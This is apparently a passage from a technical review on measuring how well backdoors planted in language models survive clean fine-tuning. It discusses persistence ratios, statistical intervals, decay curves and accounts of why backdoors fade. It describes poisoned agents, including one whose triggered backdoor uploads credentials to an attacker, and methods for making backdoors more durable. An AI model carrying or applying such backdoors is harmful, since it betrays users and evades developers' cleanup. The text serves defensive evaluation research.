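In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the cleanup round reduced BadNet's attack success rate on triggered reviews from 100% to 70% and BadEdit's from 69% to 48%. Dividing the rate after cleanup by the rate before gives 70.0% for BadNet and 69.6% for BadEdit, so the two backdoors are about equally durable by that measure. But BadNet is still the greater threat after cleanup because it succeeds more often.

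A less effective backdoor can even have the higher ratio. After the cleanup round in LLaMA3.2-1B, BadNet-CE worked on 77 of every 100 triggered reviews and BadEdit on only 53, yet BadNet-CE's ratio was 77% and BadEdit's was 108%. BadEdit's ratio is high partly because its ASR was already low before fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues note that this low ASR limits its practical use. They also describe its persistence after the cross-task round as nearly perfect in all models, which fits the two larger models but not the smallest, where the ratio was 73.9%.

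The absolute drop favours weak backdoors even more. BadNet reached only 46% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so it could lose at most 46 points, and it fell to zero. BadNet-CE in LLaMA3.2-1B fell by 71 points over the two rounds but still worked on 29% of triggered reviews. By this measure, BadNet was more persistent, even though it vanished and BadNet-CE partly survived.

BadNet's starting ASR of 46% also shows why the final ASR cannot replace the ratio. According to Cui and colleagues, unoptimised triggers become less reliable as models get larger, so this backdoor was already weak before any clean training. Its final ASR of 0%, against 100% for P-Trojan, reflects both that weak start and a complete loss afterwards. If fine-tuning had had no effect, BadNet's final ASR would still have been 46%, less than half of P-Trojan's, but its ratio would correctly have been 100%.

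Persistence can be calculated by dividing attack success after fine-tuning by attack success before. This ratio corrects for differences in initial strength only if fine-tuning weakens all backdoors by the same proportion, which isn't guaranteed. For example, fine-tuning on clean data might remove a backdoor from the prompts where it barely works and leave it intact on the rest. The ratio would then depend on how many prompts of each kind there were before fine-tuning.

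### What a start of 100% leaves out

Attack success rate (ASR) cannot exceed 100%, so backdoors of different strengths can have the same ASR before fine-tuning. Suppose two released models always give their most likely reply. The backdoor succeeds on a triggered review whenever the target reply's lead over the next-best reply is above zero. In the first model the leads all lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and in the second they all lie between 5 and 6, so both have an ASR of 100%. If clean fine-tuning reduces every lead by 2, the first model's ASR falls to 0% and the second's stays at 100%. The ratio of ASR after fine-tuning to ASR before is then 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, although the training weakened both backdoors by the same amount.

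Seven of the twelve backdoors in the table started with an ASR of 100%, and their final ASRs range from 10% to 100%. Part of that spread may come from initial differences in strength that ASR cannot show once it reaches 100%. An attacker doesn't care whether a backdoor survives because it started out stronger or for some other reason. But a researcher who wants to know whether P-Trojan's trigger changes the effect of clean training, or only makes the backdoor stronger at the start, needs a measure that has not reached its limit, such as the perplexity of the target reply.

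These seven backdoors started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, so the ratio equals their final ASR and adds no information. They include P-Trojan in all three models, so its reported persistence of 99% to 100% is its final ASR.

### Ratios above 100% and starts near zero

Cui and colleagues report a persistence of 100% for BadEdit in LLaMA3.2-1B after both rounds, but by their definition the values should be 53/49 (108%) and 55/49 (112%). They also report 100% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where attack success rose from 53% to 54% and persistence should be 102%. All three entries are consistent with a cap at 100%, though their definition does not mention one.

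Capping the ratio at 100% removes evidence that a backdoor may have grown stronger, and it also lowers averages. Suppose fine-tuning has no effect, and two backdoors with an ASR of 50% score 55% and 45% on the second test by chance. Their ratios are 110% and 90%, which correctly average 100%. With the cap, the average is 95%, so fine-tuning appears to have weakened the backdoors. This error grows as the results vary more by chance.

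Studies of defences often use a score with the same flaw. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) introduced the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which combines the drop in ASR with the loss of clean accuracy. With $C_0$ and $C_1$ for clean accuracy before and after the defence, and all rates written as fractions,

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max(0, A_0 - A_1) - \max(0, C_0 - C_1) + 1\big].$$

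A defence that takes the ASR from 100% to 0% without losing accuracy scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. A rise in ASR counts as no change, and so does a rise in accuracy. For BadEdit in LLaMA3.2-1B, the cleanup round raised the ASR from 49% to 53% and clean accuracy from 87.9% to 90.2%, so it would score 0.5. The 2023 paper justifies ignoring rises in ASR by noting that they are rare. In Cui and colleagues' results, the ASR rose in 5 of 24 rounds, though four of those rises were only one to four points. The public benchmark BackdoorBench still uses the rating with both caps, as *TARE* (2026) documents.

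A small starting ASR causes the opposite problem by making the ratio far too large. The ASR of BadNet-CE in Qwen2.5-1.5B was 4% after the cleanup round and 17% after the cross-task round. The final ratio is 17% when measured from release, but 425% when measured across the cross-task round alone. At a starting ASR of 1%, one additional success in 100 prompts doubles the ratio, and at 0% the ratio is undefined. When a backdoor's ASR is low before clean SFT and rises during it, as with the poisoned command-line agents of Hu and colleagues, the two ASRs are informative but their ratio is not.

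Comparing the odds of success, $A/(1-A)$, before and after fine-tuning does not work for most of these backdoors, because they start at 100% success, where the odds are infinite. For rates close to but below 100%, a ratio of odds can show changes that barely affect the ordinary ratio. Odds also treat successes and failures symmetrically.

### Subtracting the baseline

Some triggered inputs would produce the target behaviour without any backdoor. If that happens on 10% of them, a backdoor that starts at 100% and then disappears completely leaves an ASR of 10%, and the persistence ratio is 10% rather than zero. To correct this, researchers can subtract a baseline from both terms:

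$$R_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{A_1 - B_1}{A_0 - B_0},$$

where $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the baseline rates before and after clean fine-tuning. With a baseline of 10% both times, a fall from 100% to 15% gives $(15-10)/(100-10)$, or 5.6%. The uncorrected ratio is 15%, nearly three times as high.

Subtracting the baseline removes the successes that would have occurred without the backdoor. Suppose the target behaviour appears by itself on a share $B$ of the inputs, and the backdoor produces it on a share $s$ of the others. Then $A = B + (1-B)s$, so $s = (A-B)/(1-B)$. In the example, $s$ falls from 100% to 5.6%. When the baseline is the same before and after, the factor $1-B$ cancels and the ratio of the two values of $s$ is exactly the corrected ratio. When the baseline changes, the two ratios differ slightly. With a baseline of 10% before and 4% after, the corrected ratio is 12.2% and the ratio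 of the shares is 11.5%. Both are more than double the 5.6% from an unchanged baseline, so the baseline needs to be measured again after fine-tuning rather than carried over from the released model.

The correction matters more for some triggers than for others. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave the same triggered texts to backdoored classifiers and to classifiers trained only on clean data. The results below are for BERT, an older language model, classifying film reviews.

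| Trigger | ASR with backdoor | Rate without backdoor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 8.9% | 91.1 points |
| Particular sentence structure | 98.2% | 25.5% | 72.7 points |
| Rewriting in the style of poetry | 93.4% | 79.5% | 13.9 points |

Rewriting a review as poetry misleads most classifiers whether or not they contain a backdoor, so the high ASRs of all three attacks don't by themselves show that the attacks are strong. Shen and colleagues explain that some rewritten texts are so unlike the training data that errors are to be expected, while others have changed in meaning, so that the attacker's label is now correct. They call the difference in the last column the attack success rate difference (ASRD).

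Shen and colleagues did not fine-tune their models afterwards, but their figures can illustrate a test of survival. If clean fine-tuning removed the poetry backdoor entirely, the ASR would fall from 93.4% to about 79.5%. The persistence ratio would still be 85%, while the corrected ratio would be zero. Shen and colleagues define the ASRD as an absolute value, which works poorly in such a test because it is positive even when the backdoored model shows the target behaviour less often than the clean one. The two rates may be almost equal after fine-tuning, so keeping the sign avoids turning chance differences into apparent survival.

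The baseline can be either the model's own FTR or a reference model's rate on triggered inputs, and the two correct for different errors. An FTR measured on the original film reviews would not include the errors caused by the poetic rewriting itself, whereas a reference model's rate on the rewritten reviews would. But the reference model's rate would not show general damage to the backdoored model, as in Kurita and colleagues' spam filter, while an FTR would. A study that measures all four rates can calculate ASR minus FTR for the backdoored model and subtract the same difference for the reference model. The reference model has to go through the same clean fine-tuning, since that training may change the baseline too. *TARE* uses the same approach to measure the accuracy lost through defences, comparing each defended model with a "twin" that never received poisoned data but went through the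 same defence.

Cui and colleagues don't report an FTR, but their clean accuracy limits how high it could have been, because a model that refuses to classify a clean review has not labelled it correctly. For BadEdit in the smallest model, clean accuracy was 70.2% at release and 90.3% after the cleanup round, so the FTR was at most 29.8% and then at most 9.7%. Within those limits, the corrected ratio could be anywhere from 56% to 122%, compared with the published 69.6%. For P-Trojan in the same model, clean accuracy was above 91% both times, so the range is only 93% to 109%. The missing FTR hardly affects the conclusion about P-Trojan, but without it we can't tell whether BadEdit weakened at all.

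### How exact is a measured ASR?

Test inputs are a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different ASR. After SFT, the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 20 of 100 test inputs, but its true rate over all inputs of that kind might be 15% or 25%. A 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty. It is calculated by a method that would produce an interval containing the true rate for 95% of repeated samples.

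The textbook 95% confidence interval for an attack success rate is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the measured rate and $n$ is the number of inputs. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which applies to large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated evaluations where they knew the true rate. With 100 items, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was worse in smaller samples. The method fails when the measured rate is 0% or 100%, as it often is for backdoors, because $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is then zero and the interval has no width.

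Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, whose limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

With 100 inputs, the interval for the attack success rate runs from 13% to 29% for 20 successes, from 96% to 100% for 100 successes, and from 0% to 4% for none. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, made the same recommendation for single rates after running simulations with fewer than 100 items. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many inputs, and 200 successes in 1,000 still give an interval of 18% to 23%.

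These intervals matter most for weak remnants of a backdoor. Suppose attack success falls from 100% to 15%, the baseline is 10%, and the last two figures come from 100 inputs each. If the two samples are treated as independent, the difference of 5 percentage points has an interval from about −4 to 14. The corrected ratio of 5.6% is therefore compatible with no surviving backdoor, and also with one about three times as strong as estimated.

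The calculation assumes that every input provides new information. Twenty prompts with five attempts each also produce 100 outputs, but if the backdoor always works on some prompts and never on others, the test has effectively sampled only 20 cases. Writing many prompts from one template causes the same problem. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals that ignored such groups were too narrow, and the usual correction for grouping still failed in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between groups reached the intended accuracy.

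The persistence calculation also assumes that the scoring is correct. When a judge model labels outputs as successes or failures, its mistakes add an error that more test inputs won't remove. Arawjo shows that good agreement between a judge and human raters does not prevent false findings, and recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. A person labels a random sample of the outputs, and the average difference between the person's labels and the judge's is used to adjust the judge's overall rate. In the simplest form, if the judge's labels give an ASR of 30%, but in a sample of 25 outputs the judge labels 9 as successes and a person labels 7, the estimate falls by 2/25, or 8 percentage points, to 22%. The adjusted rate has a wider confidence interval because 25 labels are a small sample. To test whether a backdoor survives, the person has to label outputs from both before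 and after fine-tuning, because the judge may make different mistakes on each.

### How exact is a ratio?

A persistence ratio inherits the uncertainty of both ASRs. Its interval is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale. If the backdoor succeeded on $x_0$ of $n_0$ inputs before fine-tuning and on $x_1$ of $n_1$ different inputs afterwards, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm, as given by MedCalc's *Relative risk calculator*, is

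$$\text{SE}(\ln R) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{x_1} - \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{x_0} - \frac{1}{n_0}} .$$

Multiplying and dividing $R$ by $e^{1.96\,\text{SE}}$ gives the limits of the 95% interval.

Cui and colleagues do not state how many prompts they tested, but every ASR in their tables is a whole percentage, which would be consistent with 100 prompts. If they tested 100, BadEdit went from 53 successes to 54 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The ratio is 102%, with a standard error of 0.132 and an interval from 79% to 132%, so the data are compatible with the backdoor losing a fifth of its strength or gaining almost a third. For the rise from 49% to 55% in LLaMA3.2-1B, the interval runs from 86% to 147%, so the increase that the cap removed may have been due to chance.

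The ratio is also less precise when attack success is low before fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, BadNet and BadEdit both had ratios of about 70% after the cleanup round, but the interval is 62% to 80% for BadNet and 55% to 89% for BadEdit. Showing that the two are equally durable would take much more data. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, which can add uncertainty.

### Testing the same prompts twice

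The formula for independent samples allows for the chance that one set of prompts was harder than the other. That cannot happen when researchers use the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. If the backdoor works easily on a prompt, it will tend to work both times, so the prompt's difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Bowyer and colleagues make this point about evaluations in general, and add that pairing increases the uncertainty in the less common case where success on one test goes with failure on the other.

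To benefit from pairing, researchers need to know what happened to individual prompts. Let $k$ be the number on which the backdoor worked both times, $l$ the number it lost and $g$ the number it gained. The ratio is $(k+g)/(k+l)$, and the standard error of its logarithm is

$$\text{SE}(\ln R) = \sqrt{\frac{l+g}{(k+l)(k+g)}} .$$

Suppose the successes rose from 53 to 54 because the backdoor stopped working on 2 prompts and started working on 3 others. The interval for the ratio is then 94% to 111%, about a third as wide as before. But the totals would be the same if it had stopped working on 46 prompts and started working on 47 others, and the interval would then be 72% to 145%. We therefore cannot tell from the two ASRs alone whether fine-tuning left the backdoor almost untouched or changed the response to 93 of the 100 prompts.

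For small samples, there are better methods than this approximation. *Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Binomial Proportions Based on Paired Data* (Bonett and Price, 2006) builds an interval for the ratio by combining two Wilson intervals, and gives formulas for choosing the sample size in advance. For the drop in percentage points, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. Based on later simulations, Arawjo favours a simpler interval, also by Bonett and Price, because it was more reliable in the worst cases and faster to calculate. With 2 prompts lost and 3 gained, this simpler interval runs from −4 to +6 points, while treating the samples as independent gives −13 to +15. Arawjo and Bowyer's team both advise against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data, because its intervals were usually too narrow in small samples.

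Arawjo also recommends a version of McNemar's test to check whether a paired change is more than chance. The test ignores prompts that gave the same result before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, each remaining prompt would be as likely to be lost as gained. BadEdit's rise from 49 to 55 successes could mean 6 prompts gained and none lost, which gives a p-value of 0.016, fairly good evidence of a real increase. It could also mean 11 gained and 5 lost, which gives a p-value of 0.14, weak evidence.

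Readers can sometimes recover the missing counts from a p-value. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) does this for a medical study of 60 matched pairs of patients, one with a fungal infection and one without. The study reported only the death rates, equivalent to 42 deaths with the infection and 30 without, and a p-value of 0.023 from McNemar's test. The test compares the number of pairs in which only the infected patient died with the number in which only the uninfected patient died. Its statistic is the difference between these two numbers divided by the square root of their sum. A p-value of 0.023 corresponds to a statistic of 2.27, and the difference is 12, so the sum must be $(12/2.27)^2$, or about 28. The two numbers are therefore 20 and 8, which give a ratio of death rates of 0.71 with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.95. The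 same arithmetic works for a backdoor study that reports both ASRs, the number of prompts and a p-value from this test. Without the p-value, readers need the researchers to publish how many prompts the attack succeeded on both before and after fine-tuning, only before, and only after.

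## How does attack success change as fine-tuning goes on?

A persistence ratio compares a backdoor at two moments, when the model is released and when clean fine-tuning ends. Researchers choose when to end the fine-tuning, and that choice can determine which of two backdoors looks more durable. If they also test the model at intervals during fine-tuning, they get a decay curve, which plots the ASR against the amount of clean training.

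### Curves that cross

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) plots such curves for Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and mixed in poisoned text that taught the model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They varied how many training batches (the groups of examples the model processes in one step) contained poison and how much poison each poisoned batch contained. Once the ASR was close to 100%, they continued training on clean text only.

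The backdoors from three mixtures all started with an attack success rate (ASR) near 100%, then decayed differently. One lost strength faster than another at first but had the higher ASR of the two after 3,000 clean steps. Stopping early would have reversed their ranking, whether by final ASR or by persistence ratio.

Souly and colleagues write that three data points are too few for any claim about how the mixture affects persistence, but they remark that persistence "isn't even a 1-dimensional property". A single crossing of the curves shows that a ranking can depend on when fine-tuning stops, although a new pair of training runs with the same two mixtures might not cross again.

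The attack success curves of two backdoors could cross because a backdoor can be harder to remove on some prompts than on others. Suppose one backdoor is easy to remove on 60% of prompts and very hard to remove on the other 40%, while a second is moderately hard to remove on all prompts. The first backdoor's success rate falls quickly from 100% to 40% and stays there. The second's stays at 100% for longer and then collapses. Which backdoor seems more persistent depends on when you test them, so a single test can't show the difference.

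Measuring ASR only at the end of a long fine-tuning run can also make backdoors look equally durable when one lasted much longer than another. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless data. After 100,000 clean examples, the ASR was close to zero, however many poisoned examples they had used.

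### Lifespan, half-life and area

One way to use more of the curve is to count how long the backdoor keeps working. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, did this for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. An attacker who controls a few devices can plant a backdoor, but once those devices drop out, the honest ones go on training the model. The study defines a backdoor's lifespan as

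$$l = \max\{t : A(t) > \kappa\},$$

where $t$ counts rounds of training after the attacker has left, $A(t)$ is the ASR at that time and $\kappa$ is a threshold, normally 50%.

In a model that predicts the next word of Reddit posts, the success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. A backdoor planted with the Neurotoxin method stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170, so it lasted about six times as long by the first threshold and at least seven times as long by the second. The choice of threshold hardly matters here, but for curves with different shapes it can change which backdoor lasts longer.

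The half-life is the amount of clean training after which the ASR has fallen to half its starting value. It resembles a lifespan, but the threshold moves with the start, so a backdoor that begins at 60% has to fall to 30%. The area under the curve uses every measurement. Dividing the area by the length of the training, $T$, gives the average ASR over that period:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T A(t)\,dt .$$

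If the backdoor starts at 100% success and prompts that stop working never work again, the half-life is the median time that a prompt keeps working. If the curve also reaches zero, the area under it is the mean time. The two measures often differ because medians and means often do.

The following example is invented. Three backdoors go through the same 2,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, with a test every 500 steps.

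| | Backdoor A | Backdoor B | Backdoor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR at release | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| After 500 steps | 90% | 48% | 55% |
| After 1,000 steps | 60% | 48% | 45% |
| After 1,500 steps | 10% | 48% | 35% |
| After 2,000 steps | 0% | 48% | 25% |
| First test below 50% | 1,500 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
| First test at or below half the starting ASR | 1,500 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
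| Average ASR over 2,000 steps | 52.5% | 54.5% | 44.4% |

Backdoor A has the longest lifespan, C has the longest half-life, and B has the highest average and final ASR. These results also depend on the threshold and the length of the test. With a threshold of 40% instead of 50%, B goes from the shortest lifespan to the longest, because its ASR never falls that low. If the test had ended after 1,000 steps, A would have had a higher average than B, 85% versus 61%.

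The best summary depends on its purpose. A developer who plans a fixed amount of fine-tuning needs the ASR after that amount. An attacker who doesn't know how long a user will train might care about the average ASR over the plausible range, while a researcher comparing how quickly backdoors weaken relative to their initial strength may prefer the half-life. Publishing the whole curve lets readers calculate whichever summary they need.

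Lifespan needs care when the ASR rises again during fine-tuning, because *Neurotoxin* defines it in two ways that can then disagree. The paper's wording refers to the first time the ASR drops below the threshold, but its formula gives the last time the ASR is above it. These are the same only if the ASR crosses the threshold once. For example, the ASR of the BadEdit backdoor in LLaMA3.2-1B started at 49% and rose to 53% and then 55% over two rounds of fine-tuning. With a 50% threshold, the backdoor's lifespan is zero by the wording, but by the formula it lasts at least until the experiment ended.

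Chance can produce the same ambiguity. Suppose the true ASR stays at 60% and researchers test it with 100 new prompts at each of 20 checkpoints. The probability that at least one result falls below a 50% threshold is about 29%, so using the first such result as the end of the backdoor's lifespan tends to make the lifespan too short. Using the last result above the threshold tends to make it too long. Requiring two or three low results in a row makes the measure less sensitive to a single unlucky test. If a backdoor stays above the threshold for a full run of 2,000 steps, its lifespan is "more than 2,000 steps".

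### Decay that slows down

A half-life is most useful when decay is exponential, because the same proportion then disappears in every equal interval. Backdoors may not decay this way. In one test, Souly and colleagues gave Pythia five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then finished the schedule on clean text. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, which means that each doubling of the number of steps removes about the same number of percentage points. If the ASR falls by 10 points between steps 100 and 200, it takes until step 400 to fall by another 10. Evenly spaced tests would miss most of the early change, so it makes sense to test at steps such as 50, 100, 200 and 400.

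The same experiment showed that a backdoor can become more precise while it weakens. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. Poisoning had lowered it somewhat, and clean training quickly restored it to nearly 100%, while the ASR declined slowly.

Zhan and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they extended the SFT of their 7-billion-parameter coding agent. The first 3,000 updates reduced the ASR from 100% to 20%. After another 3,100 updates, the ASR was still 17%, whereas exponential decay at the earlier rate, a half-life of about 1,300 updates, would have left roughly 4%. The ASR also fluctuated during SFT.

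The backdoor could still weaken after that plateau. Starting from a model saved near the end of the extended run, Zhan and colleagues tried two continuations. With the same data, the ASR stayed at 16% for the 800 updates they tested, possibly because a model changes little when it sees data it has already learned. With 4,871 examples the model had never seen, the ASR fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. The experiment can't show that novelty alone restarted the decay, because the second continuation ran for longer and its examples recorded failed attempts at programming tasks, while the original ones recorded successes. It does show that a plateau may depend on the training data as much as on the backdoor.

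### A backdoor that appears during clean training

The ASR can also rise during clean training, as it did in Hu and colleagues' command-line agents. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The trigger was either a rare string or an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, and it was meant to make the model produce a malicious command.

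The team compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which the trigger led to the command, while others stated the link between trigger and command as fact in ordinary prose. All later training was clean. It began with SFT on about 150,000 examples of terminal commands, general instructions and safe answers, followed by DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and then RL on 200 terminal tasks.

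The table gives the ASR over 32 attempts (Pass@32) for the prose documents, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File paths | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File paths | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File paths | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
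| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

In every row, the ASR rises during SFT, hardly changes during DPO, and falls somewhat or stays about the same during RL. The imitation conversations worked much less well. In the largest model with the file-path trigger, their ASR was 0.0% after pretraining, 3.3% after SFT, 3.8% after DPO and 3.2% after RL. Hu and colleagues suggest that later conversations easily overwrite a learned pattern of response, while a learned "fact" can carry over to new formats. Their experiments do not test this explanation directly.

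The ASR after pretraining cannot be the baseline for a persistence ratio because the models had not yet learned the test's conversation format. They also scored about zero on ordinary terminal tasks.

The 30.2% average for the largest model before SFT comes from three runs, at 1.3%, about 4% and 85.0%. After SFT, all three were between 83.8% and 97.7%. A persistence ratio would be about 1 for the run that started at 85.0% and more than 60 for the run that started at 1.3%, although the agents ended up with similar backdoors. For the imitation conversations in that model, the ratio would be undefined because the rate before SFT was zero.

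A ratio that uses the ASR after SFT as its baseline is meaningful, because the model has learned the test's format by both measurements. For the file-path trigger, the ASR after RL was 101% of the ASR after SFT in the largest model and 93% in the middle-sized one. For the rare-string trigger in the largest model, it was 80%. These figures cover only DPO and RL. For SFT, the results show only the net effect of learning the format, which raised the ASR, and any loss of the backdoor, which may also have occurred and would have lowered it.

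To separate the two, researchers could measure how probable the malicious command is after the trigger in plain text, with no conversation format, before and after SFT. Testing more often during SFT would also help. Hu and colleagues tested the models only at the end of each stage, so they could not distinguish a backdoor that weakened and recovered within SFT from one that grew steadily.

### Why the attack success falls: the gradient account

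Researchers explain the decay in two ways. The first extends Kurita and colleagues' calculation, in which one step of fine-tuning on clean data with learning rate $\eta$ changes the backdoor loss by about $-\eta\,\nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c$. These small changes add up over a whole run.

Zhan and colleagues use this formula to define two properties of a released model. Strength measures how low the backdoor loss is at the start, and compatibility measures how far the clean gradient points in the direction of the backdoor gradient:

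$$S = -\log(L_b + \epsilon), \qquad C = \frac{\nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c}{\lVert \nabla L_b \rVert},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. $C$ has the same sign as the dot product, so a positive value predicts that the first clean step will strengthen the backdoor.

To test whether these properties matter beyond the first step, the team made many versions of one backdoored model and put them through the same SFT. Among versions with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Among versions of similar strength, ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated attacks, because the versions shared a trigger, a target and a starting model. However, the controls were only approximate, and the team measured compatibility on the same clean data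 it then used for SFT. Someone trying to predict ASR after SFT would not normally have access to the developer's training data.

The two numbers are less informative across different models. Zhan and colleagues also trained more durable versions of their backdoors in agents of three sizes:

| Agent (parameters) | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% |
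| 7 billion | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% |
| 30 billion | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% |

The largest agent had the highest strength and compatibility, but its attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning was half the mid-sized agent's. Compatibility was positive in all three agents, so the first step should have strengthened every backdoor, but by the end of training each one failed on many triggered inputs. The team measured compatibility here on separate clean data, and the gradients can change over 3,000 updates.

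We also have reason to expect to learn little from the first step. The predicted change is $-\eta\,\lVert \nabla L_b \rVert\, C$. When training has pushed the backdoor loss almost to its minimum, the backdoor gradient is close to zero, so the predicted change is too, whatever the value of $C$. To explain how such a backdoor can still disappear, we need to know how the loss changes further from the starting point.

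### Why the attack success falls: the loss-basin account

*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the backdoor loss as a landscape over the model's weights, with the released model in a basin where the loss is low and the backdoor works. If the basin is narrow and steep, even a small change to the weights during fine-tuning moves the model out of it, and the backdoor stops working. This can happen even when the clean fine-tuning data have nothing to do with the trigger.

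A second-order approximation shows how this account relates to the previous one. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\delta$, then

$$L_b(\theta + \delta) \approx L_b(\theta) + \nabla L_b \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta ,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes the curvature of the backdoor loss. The gradient account concerns the middle term. At the bottom of a basin that term vanishes, and the curvature decides how quickly the loss rises. Since the last term grows with the square of the distance, moving twice as far raises the loss four times as much. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and either term may matter more at a given stage of training.

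Zhao and colleagues support their account by changing the weights of backdoored models along two perpendicular directions and measuring the backdoor loss at each point. They found narrow, sharp basins after ordinary poisoning. They then trained backdoors in a way that widened the basins and fine-tuned the models on film reviews, mathematics problems or general instructions. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* reports that these backdoors kept a high ASR across three small language models. This second experiment is stronger evidence than the loss measurements, because two directions are a tiny part of a space with around a billion dimensions and fine-tuning may move the weights in others. But training that widens a basin might also make the backdoor stronger at the start, so a fair test would compare backdoors with equal initial loss.

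Earlier work also links flatter loss regions to longer-lasting backdoors. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang and colleagues estimated the curvature of the backdoor loss in an image classifier, using the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue. Both were highest for the ordinary backdoor, which also had a shorter lifespan than the Neurotoxin backdoor. *Flatness aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) likewise reports that backdoors in flatter regions resist fine-tuning better.

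### Why the loss can move before the ASR

Both accounts predict changes in the backdoor loss, which can rise a lot before the ASR changes. In Zhan and colleagues' test, the model always picks the most likely next token. If it gives the whole malicious command a probability above 50%, every token in the command must also have a probability above 50%, so the model will produce the command. A probability of 50% for the command corresponds to a loss of $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69, so the attack succeeds on any prompt where the loss is below that value.

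Their original backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model had a strength of 10.9, which corresponds to an average loss of no more than about 0.00002 if the logarithm is natural. On a prompt with that loss, the loss could rise more than 30,000-fold before the output could change. A decay curve may therefore stay at 100% for many steps while the backdoor weakens, then drop abruptly when the loss on many prompts becomes high enough to change the output at about the same time.

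Recording the loss at each checkpoint would reveal this hidden weakening, but averaging the loss over prompts can be misleading. If 99 prompts have a loss near zero and one has a loss of 100, the average is about 1, which is above the 0.69 limit even though the attack still works on 99% of the prompts. The losses for individual prompts show whether the backdoor is weakening across all prompts or has failed on only a few.

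## How much does the result depend on the kind of fine-tuning?

After clean fine-tuning, the same backdoor can keep most of its ASR or lose nearly all of it, depending on the data, the learning rate and the number of updates. The best evidence comes from the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues trained in 2026, because they put one kind of backdoor through several versions of the same pipeline.

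### One backdoor in three coding agents

Zhan and colleagues turned open models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters into agents that fix software bugs. They planted a backdoor that makes the agent upload a file of credentials to an attacker's server when it reads a certain comment in the code. They then trained the agents further, as an unsuspecting developer would, starting with SFT on 5,000 records of successful bug fixes. This stage ran for 3,000 updates with eight records each, so the agents saw each record about five times.

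The model then went through 150 steps of RL on 1,600 other programming tasks, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times and training makes the better attempts more likely. An attempt received full reward for fixing the bug and partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one. The sets of bug-fixing tasks for planting the backdoor, SFT and testing did not overlap.

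The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 triggered inputs for the original backdoor and for the version the team made more durable before release.

| Agent (parameters) | Original, at release | Original, after SFT | Original, after RL | Strengthened, after SFT | Strengthened, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
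| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

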